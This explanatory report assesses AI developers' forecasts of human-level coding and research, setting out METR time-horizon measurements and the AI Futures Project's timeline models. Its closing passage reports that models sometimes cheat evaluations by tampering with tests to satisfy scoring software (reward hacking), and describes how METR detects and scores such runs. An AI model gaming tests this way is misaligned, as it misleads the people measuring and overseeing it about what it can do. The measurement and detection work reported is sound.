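# How much weight to give AI developers' forecasts of human-level coding and scientific discovery

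## What have AI developers forecast, and for when?

Several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have given dates by which they expect their systems to write software, do AI research or make scientific discoveries as well as people do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to build a machine that does AI research by March 2028. Anthropic told the White House science office in March 2025 to expect AI that outdoes leading experts in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AI with the full range of human mental abilities within two to three years. Each is a milestone forecast, meaning a claim that AI will be able to do a named kind of work by a named date.

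Most of the systems concerned are language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train a model by having computers work through an enormous body of text and adjust the model's numerical settings to improve its predictions. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, so a user can give it a job and come back later.

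Beyond sales, programming and research interest AI companies because AI systems are software, and a model that could do AI research might help build a better model, which might help build the next. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, expected AI research done by AI to become the main influence on the pace of progress "within the next few years".

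Researchers follow that progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score models. One benchmark, SWE-Bench, consists of real problems that programmers have reported in software projects on GitHub. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 455* that the best score on it rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% by May 2026, and added that at scores this high, faults in the test itself affect the results. Milestone forecasts, however, usually concern work that nobody has turned into a test. Few developers supply an operationalisation, meaning a statement of what someone would measure to settle whether the milestone has arrived, and who would measure it.

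### How firmly a speaker commits to a date

Companies and their staff attach dates to milestones in five ways, and a missed date means something different in each case.

A target is a date that a company is working towards. OpenAI reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" in its post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). Managers choose targets partly to organise work, so a target need not be the date they think most likely. They can also miss it deliberately. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe, and it had paused part of its training that summer after a security incident.

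In his newsletter in May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at "60%+". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives a second figure of his, 30% by 2027. A reader can use the two figures to estimate Clark's median date, by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his probability rises from 30% to 60% during 2028. If it rises at a steady rate, it passes 50% around the end of August, or slightly earlier if "60%+" means more than 60%. Most forecasters say only that they "expect" an event, which could mean a probability of 55% or 95%.

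A statement that something may happen, could happen or is plausible is weaker still. When Sam Altman first publicly gave the March 2028 date, in October 2025, he said "we think it is plausible" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses similar wording in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that powerful AI, his name for systems that outdo leading experts in most fields and work alone for long periods, "could be as little as 1–2 years away", and in the same sentence that it could be "considerably further out". That statement is consistent with arrival in either 2027 or 2045.

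A conditional forecast ties the date to a trend. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is the likely result "if these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer". A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or its compute. If powerful AI has not arrived by mid-2028, Amodei could still say that the trend had broken and that the condition of his forecast had not been met.

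Finally, some forecasts are personal views, which someone at a company expresses but the company does not adopt. Hassabis gave a journalist his forecast of two to three years in Mint's profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Elon Musk claimed in August 2026, as reported by Free Press Journal, that AI would surpass people at all purely digital work by the end of 2027. A personal view can also fall into any of the other categories. For example, Clark's newsletter gives a personal view with a probability.

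Leaving aside forecasts that have already fallen due, such as Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, the main ones still open in December 2026 were these:

| Speaker and source | Wording | Made | Date forecast | What should exist by then | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, submission to the White House science office | "late 2026 or early 2027" | March 2025 | Late 2026 to early 2027 | Powerful AI | Company forecast, no probability given |
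| Altman, in Engadget | "by March 2028, we have a legitimate AI researcher" | October 2025 | March 2028 | An AI that does research itself | Plausible |
| Amodei | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028 at the earliest | Powerful AI | Could |
| Clark | "likely chance (60%+)" | May 2026 | End of 2028 | An AI able to build its own successor without people | Probability; personal view |
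| Altman and Pachocki | "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" | June 2026 | March 2028 | AI systems working "in tandem" with OpenAI's researchers | May |
| Amodei | "likely", if scaling laws continue "a year or two longer" | June 2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Powerful AI | Conditional |
| Musk, in Free Press Journal | Paraphrase only: any purely digital task, better than people | August 2026 | End of 2027 | AI that outdoes people at all digital work | Personal view, no probability given |
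| OpenAI | "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | September 2026 | March 2028 | An AI that does research under human supervision | Target |
| Hassabis, in Mint | "It's soon"; within two to three years | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | AGI: the full cognitive range of the human brain | Personal view, no probability given |

All nine dates fall between late 2026 and late 2029, but they show less agreement than that range suggests, because seven come from two companies and three of those seven are the same OpenAI date in different words. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) compares Hassabis's estimate with one Amodei gave at Davos in January 2025, when he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years. The article cautions that the two men define their milestones differently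 and that giving the same number does not make either of them right.

### OpenAI: the same date, a different milestone

The March 2028 date goes back to a livestream in the last week of October 2025, in which Altman said OpenAI might plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI described the later system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" (TechCrunch, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

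Reporters made the statement firmer as they passed it on. TechCrunch's headline used "will have" where Altman had said "plausible". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, called it a plan and explained that the AI researcher would handle entire research projects by itself. The Information singled out Pachocki's "very specific prediction". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that the dates came up in reply to a question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, would happen. A reader of that report could easily take March 2028 for OpenAI's AGI date, but Altman had given a date for something narrower.

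OpenAI's ambition had, if anything, grown by March 2026. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that the company had made the automated researcher its "North Star" and wanted a full system of many cooperating agents by 2028. Pachocki pictured "a whole research lab in a data center".

In June, Altman and Pachocki changed the wording, writing that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) read this as a retreat from fully autonomous research, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. Altman and Pachocki themselves gave social reasons. They wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep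 deciding what is worth doing. But the same post still listed "Build an automated AI researcher" as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. In September, OpenAI returned to the older name and again gave March 2028 as the date, this time for a researcher that "can work under human supervision".

OpenAI has kept the same date but varied its description of the goal, and the differences are large enough to decide whether it succeeds. Under the October 2025 description, an AI system has to deliver a larger research project alone. Supervision need not lower that bar, because people can watch a system that is able to finish the project without them. The June wording does lower it, because a "significant fraction" has no threshold and nobody has said what it is a fraction of. OpenAI could already claim success if the fraction is of working time. By mid-August 2026, by its own count, agents in its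 research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But OpenAI is far from the goal if the fraction is of judgement. Fortune (2026) noted from the same disclosures that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what researchers handed over, and that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

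The rewording makes the forecast harder to check, even if OpenAI had innocent reasons for it. OpenAI declared its research-intern goal met in September 2026 "according to our measurements". Unless it publishes a test beforehand, it will also judge its own work in March 2028, with at least two descriptions of the milestone to choose from. It may have changed the description because developers know more about a system's final form when it is one year away than when it is two years away, and it may have added human control because it had thought harder about safety.

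### Google DeepMind: the same milestone, an earlier date

Hassabis, by contrast, has kept nearly the same definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, but has moved his date closer several times within a year. In December 2025 he told the news site Axios that AGI might be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and he repeated that range at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named compute as the biggest bottleneck, according to the chronology in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In May, after Google's annual developer conference, he gave 2029 or 2030, as NDTV reported. About ten days after his conference talk, he said at Stanford "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". In October he gave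 the forecast of two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

Five to ten years from January 2026 is 2031 to 2036, with a midpoint in mid-2033. Two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029, with a midpoint in spring 2029. In nine months, the midpoint moved more than four years earlier and the range narrowed from five years to one. Most of the movement came before the end of the Stanford talk.

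Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares Hassabis's statements at Davos and Stanford. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of the claims companies make for language models. He shares the demanding definition of AGI that Hassabis gave at Davos, which requires a system to come up with a great conjecture rather than just solve one, or a theory of physics on the level of general relativity, or a new genre of art. Hassabis also required the physical skill of an athlete. He judged the systems of January 2026 to be "nowhere near" this. Marcus agrees with the reasoning Hassabis gave then and, for the same reasons, expects no AGI this decade.

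The criticism may be unfair if Hassabis changed his date because he had learned something. In May he told Axios that AI agents were in effect a practice run for AGI. 澎湃新闻 also points to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he heads, although the company had not yet begun its first trial in people. Neither development is a new theory of physics, and the reports of his October date do not describe a solution to any of the gaps he had listed in an April interview, among them continuous learning from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. The milestone may also have moved a little after all, because the definition in Mint's profile covers only cognition and does not mention athletes.

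Two more things weaken the October date as evidence. First, according to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That is a respectable aim, but it means he had a purpose besides stating his best estimate. Second, the phrase "nearer and nearer", taken at face value, raises the question of whether Hassabis himself expects to revise his estimate of two to three years again. A run of surprises can push an honest forecaster in the same direction several times, but if he can foresee the direction of his next revision, he should make it now.

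Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that since August Hassabis has been Alphabet's chief scientist and chairman of DeepMind, and no longer manages the laboratory from day to day. The dates he forecasts are his own, and Google has not announced a target.

### Anthropic: from an expected date to an earliest date

Anthropic has also moved its dates for powerful AI, though more quietly. In its March 2025 submission, the company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Ten months later, Amodei said it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", which put the earliest arrival between January 2027 and January 2028 and set no latest date. The period Anthropic had originally expected was now, at best, the earliest possible. By June 2026 Amodei was again speaking of "a year or two", now on condition that scaling laws held, which moved the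 dates back another five months, to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

His stated confidence varies between passages. The January essay opens with a warning that nothing in it "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines. He then sees "a strong chance" that powerful AI could come very soon. In a later passage on chip exports to China, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he says the critical period for building it is "very likely" to fall within the next several years. These statements are compatible, since a longer period can carry a higher probability. Semafor condensed the essay to the claim that world-transforming AI "could be two years away", which is accurate but omits his caveat that it could also be "considerably further out".

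Amodei's September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", also affects the dates. He argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly than before, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay or parts of it. Amodei's June forecast assumed that the trend would continue. If the companies do slow down, powerful AI could arrive after mid-2028 without showing that he had misjudged the technology. The International Business Times article also says that Anthropic's "published timeline" still places recursive self-improvement in early 2027. It gives no source, and the date resembles the one in the March 2025 submission, which was about powerful AI, so the claim deserves little weight.

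Clark's forecast is easier to examine because he explained where it came from. He did not expect a model to build its successor in 2026, but he thought a smaller model, well behind the leading ones, could train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. This might be harder with the leading models, which cost far more and depend on the work of many people. He called his conclusion reluctant and wrote that it rested primarily on public information: research papers and companies' released products. Clark's role as a co-founder of Anthropic is therefore no reason to assume that secret results support the 60%, and an outsider could have gathered most of the same evidence and disputed his conclusion.

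Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also changed Clark's milestone from an ability to an event. Clark described a system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", but Axios reported a 60%+ chance of a model "fully training its successor" by the end of 2028. If a company had a system with that ability but kept its researchers involved for reasons of safety or cost, Clark's forecast would come true and Axios's version might not. Clark told Axios that he was looking at a trend whose speed, "if anything", would increase.

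### Wider claims and looser ones

Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, made his August 2026 claim in a reply on the social network X to Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel. He excluded physical work, which he called "shaping atoms". Free Press Journal's report of the claim lists occupations from coding and research to legal work, accounting and scientific modelling, but the list comes from a summary that other people were circulating on X, so Musk may not have named them all.

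Even without the list, this is the boldest forecast in the table. AI research is digital work, apart from building chips and data centres, so an AI that surpassed people at every digital task by the end of 2027 could also write all the code at an AI company, do the research and train the next model. Musk's claim therefore can't be more probable than any of these narrower milestones. Someone who accepts Clark's 30% for a self-building model by the end of 2027 has to give Musk's claim at most 30%, and presumably much less, because it also covers law, accounting and design. Musk gave no probability. Gizmodo pointed out that his AGI date had earlier slipped from 2025 to 2026.

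A Fortune headline that ran beside Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports a similarly broad claim from Microsoft's AI chief, who gives it 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI". A headline is poor evidence of anyone's exact words, and this one is undated, so it is unclear when the 18 months end. For all office work to be automated, AI would also have to be able to do it, and employers, customers and regulators would have to let it. The forecast could therefore fail even if the technology is ready.

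OpenAI's leaders have also discussed when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might arrive. In October 2025, Pachocki thought it was possible that existing methods were "less than a decade away" from it. In February 2026, Altman said at a summit in India that it could come within two years, according to NDTV. Both are statements of possibility, so they are consistent despite the different timeframes.

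Altman's most recent remarks are even less specific. At an Amazon conference on 1 December 2026, he said that by the end of 2027 what people expect AI to do "will just have totally changed", and that OpenAI's next class of models would help to "discover new science", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance': OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). Events could refute neither remark, because the first names no milestone and the second gives only a loose one, with no date other than the models' release.

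### What the milestones mean

Four terms recur in forecasts of this kind, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

An automated coder is an AI system that could do all the programming of an AI project in place of its human programmers. This includes writing, testing and repairing code, but not choosing what to investigate. Independent forecasters use the term, but it doesn't appear in any of the statements in the table. Clark relies on a similar distinction between engineering and research. In May 2026, he thought that AI could already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it was unclear how much of AI research it could take over.

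OpenAI uses the term "automated AI researcher" for a system that designs experiments, runs them and interprets the results. OpenAI has repeatedly changed its wording on how much of this work the system must do alone.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI is the longest. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything a person at a computer can use, and it works alone on tasks for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment or robots. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or as a team. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition therefore covers how many chips the developer owns and how fast they run the model, as well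 as the model's skill.

AGI is the term whose meaning varies most from speaker to speaker. NDTV defines it as matching human ability on virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the common usage. Hassabis uses it to mean every cognitive ability at its highest level. He objected to turning the term into a marketing slogan after an interviewer told him that Altman considers AGI "underdefined" and wishes everyone would agree that the field had already passed it.

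Hassabis would test an AI system by giving it only the knowledge available before one of Einstein's discoveries and seeing whether it made the discovery itself. Press reports describe two versions of this test. In Exame, the cut-off is 1901 and the system must make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. In Free Press Journal, the cut-off is 1911 and the system must arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The second version is presumably harder, although the system would already have special relativity to work from.

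Suppose that in 2028 a company has a system that writes all its code. Without human intervention, the system takes the company's best model, runs thousands of variations on known experiments, keeps whatever works and trains a better model. It is an automated coder, and it fulfils Clark's forecast. Clark thinks this could happen without great originality, because in his view AI has advanced mostly through patient engineering, by enlarging a system and fixing what breaks. But if an AI of this design were given the physics of 1911 and produced only competent variations on it, it would not be AGI by Hassabis's definition. Nor would it be powerful AI by Amodei's definition if it were mediocre at biology and wrote dull novels. A system might also pass Hassabis's test but fall short of Amodei's definition because its owner has the hardware to run only a few hundred copies of it, not millions.

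## How does a forecaster get from a trend to a date?

Developers seldom explain how they arrived at a date, but independent forecasters often do, and their method usually has four steps. First, they choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the skill they care about. Second, they fit a trend to its past values. Third, they decide what value of the proxy would count as the milestone. Finally, they allow for the gap between the proxy and real work, because a model may pass tests that resemble a programmer's job and still be unable to do the job.

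If the proxy doubles at a steady rate, the waiting time follows from one formula:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of how much the proxy still has to grow. If it has to grow eightfold, it needs three doublings, which take a year at four months each.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, devised the best-known proxy for coding ability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

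METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task has to be one connected piece of work, such as repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

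Each model then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models usually succeed at the shortest tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. In the formula that METR (2026) set out in a March analysis of its methods, the probability p that a model completes a task of length t is equivalent to

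p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR picks the values of h and β that best match each model's results. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and METR can use it with h to calculate the horizon at any other success rate. For instance, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model can be reliable on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

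METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, which METR describes as seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, and since 2024 it was only 89 days.

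Some of that speed came from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thought the new set was better but acknowledged that its mix of difficulty was probably slightly different. In March, METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, which lowered some of them by up to 20%. Most forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months.

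Choosing wrongly between the slow rate and the fast one can make a forecast outdated within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes a forecast she made when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her estimate to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By March, METR had tested a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

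### From 16 hours to a date

That model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3.1 hours.

Suppose a forecaster will call a system a human-level coder once it succeeds half the time at programming tasks one working month (167 hours) long. That is 10.4 times the starting horizon of 16 hours, so the horizon has to double 3.4 times. Counting from March 2026, this takes about 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 13.5 months if it doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven. If the forecaster instead requires a working year (2,000 hours), the horizon has to double 7.0 times, and the wait grows to 20, 28 or 49 months.

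A company might not replace its programmers with a system that fails half the time. The 80% horizon, the length of task a system completes 80% of the time, would have to double 5.8 times to reach a working month and 9.3 times to reach a working year.

| Task the system must complete | Success rate | Doublings from March 2026 | Date at 89 days a doubling | Date at four months | Date at seven months |
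|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 50% | 3.4 | January 2027 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working month | 80% | 5.8 | August 2027 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| One working year | 50% | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| One working year | 80% | 9.3 | June 2028 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

The dates span more than four and a half years, although they all come from tests of one model.

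The starting value is uncertain too. METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the one-month milestone would fall in August 2027 for a true value of 8.5 hours, or in September 2026, which has already passed, for 55 hours.

Results since 2024 point to a doubling time of three or four months. Within that range, the forecast date depends less on the doubling time than on the starting value and the choice of milestone. The doubling time moves the one-month milestone by less than four months and the one-year milestone by less than eight. The interval for the starting value corresponds to an 11-month range in the date at the four-month rate, and requiring a working year at 80% success instead of a working month at 50% adds two years. The doubling time matters more over a wider range, because the wait is proportional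 to it. Between 89 days and seven months, the figure for the whole period since 2019, it moves the two milestones by 14 and 28 months.

So the required level matters most if the recent trend continues, though the doubling time becomes just as important if the trend slows. The required level is also the hardest estimate to improve. METR can make the other two more precise by testing more models on more tasks, but these tests can't show what length of task a system must handle before a company can do without programmers.

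A reader can also start from a developer's date and calculate the time horizon that the trend implies. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, is 24 months after the test of Mythos Preview, which is enough time for six doublings if the horizon doubles every four months. The 50% horizon would then be about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, and the 80% horizon about 200 hours. OpenAI may not have chosen its target this way, but a reader who thinks that a research project takes a skilled person two years, and that a useful automated researcher should usually succeed, has a reason to expect a later date.

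### How Anthropic uses the trend

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the same data but doesn't set a required level. It reports that Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Anthropic writes that if horizons keep doubling every four months, tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year", and tasks that take weeks could follow in 2027.

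If the trend continues, twelve hours in February 2026 would become about 74 hours (nine working days) by the end of the year and almost 600 hours (15 working weeks) by the end of 2027. Anthropic's forecast for late 2027 is therefore a little more cautious than its own method implies.

Its description of the tasks is less cautious. The main text refers to tasks that models can "reliably" complete, but according to a footnote, the figures are for a 50% success rate. For Opus 4.6, the results in METR's March analysis imply a horizon of only about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. Anthropic's figure for Sonnet 3.7 is also higher than the 60 minutes in METR's January table. Anthropic's three figures imply a slowdown, with the doubling time lengthening from 2.7 months in the first year to four months in the second. If 60 minutes is used for Sonnet 3.7 instead, the doubling time barely changed,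 going from 3.1 to 3.3 months.

Anthropic acknowledges that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. It considers this unlikely because no capability it can measure has begun to level off. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as METR points out, the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and small differences in early data lead to wildly different estimates of where the curve will flatten. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no slowdown, but nobody can tell from the same data when one will begin.

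### How the AI Futures Project sets its dates

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, takes all four steps in public. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date when they began writing. But FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected.

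The group's main coding milestone is the automated coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's new task set and added results for three new models. They also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his doubling time, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier. He made the change because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is a reasonable consideration but not a measurement. The group also gave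 a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI research would be automated sooner than the group expected.

Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 is earlier than the April 2029 that the table above gives for his inputs, a working year at 80% and a doubling every four months. It can be earlier because the group's model lets progress speed up. In the model, AI systems begin to accelerate AI research, and the time horizon may grow faster than exponentially as it approaches the required level.

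A curve of that kind can largely determine the forecast date. Suppose that the first doubling after March 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a working year after 21 months, instead of the 28 it would take if every doubling took four months. The doublings also become so short that an unlimited number of them fit into 40 months. The horizon would therefore pass any required level, even a million years, by July 2029, and its present length would hardly matter. In 2025, the blogger titotal criticised the timelines model behind *AI 2027* partly for using such a curve.

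An AI system that could do tasks of every length better than people would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. If such a system is possible, the trend has to steepen eventually. But this argument doesn't show when, and the early data did not favour it. When METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

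By August 2026 the group had conceded much of the objection. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that using time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and they noted that people strongly disagree about how far the trend should bend upwards.

To fix this, they added two other proxies, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They gave uplift the most weight. In a simplified version of the model, they assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to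 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

Uplift is closer to what an AI company cares about than a test score is, but it is harder to measure. Much of the evidence came from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed. The factor of 20 is also a judgement, though the authors were less uncertain about it than about the required time horizon.

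The three proxies gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they had mostly tried not to look at the results first. Lifland also moved his dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone when his own median was 2030. By August he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

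Three months later the dates moved again, by much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as a system good enough that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the earliest dates, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

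The main reason was a METR report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR considered a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI Futures took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of its August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

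The new forecast draws on several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave a date in the second half of 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own uplift gave mid-2028. When the authors kept only the runs of their full model that matched a factor of 1.7, the median was February 2027. But that model had just made a large error, which makes it a doubtful guide to the next few months, and the authors had not settled what had gone wrong. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

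The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warned that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen. He also thought people who revised their forecasts because of the METR report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal progress.

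### What the measurements leave out

The extrapolation to a working month goes far beyond the roughly 230 tasks METR used to measure Mythos Preview, none of which was longer than 30 hours. The January set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that the set was "nearly saturated" by February, meaning that the best models could do most of it. METR later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

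METR has so few long tasks that small choices change its estimates. When it excluded the tasks it had made public, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks at which the model did unusually well. In another check, METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though the new results were better than the real ones. This happened because the model's occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

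These errors matter less for a date than for a horizon. Cutting 12 hours to seven delays the date by about three quarters of a doubling, or three months at the four-month rate. It also slows the trend a little. Measured from Opus 3's four minutes in March 2024, the doubling time would rise from 3.2 months to about 3.6. A forecaster who expects an automated coder in 2028 need not abandon that date just because METR has the wrong horizon for one model.

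Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range in the period from GPT-4 to Sonnet 3.7, so some of the rapid growth in those years may not reflect an equally rapid gain in ability. Outside that range, Fithian found that each doubling added a nearly constant amount of difficulty. This gives some support to extrapolation from recent models, but only within the range of task lengths that METR had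 tested.

Models also sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring software without doing the work, for example by tampering with the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs with keyword searches and language models, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. It has also removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to cheat on. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may miss a model that could have done the task honestly. The more often models cheat, the more a horizon depends on how METR scores these runs.

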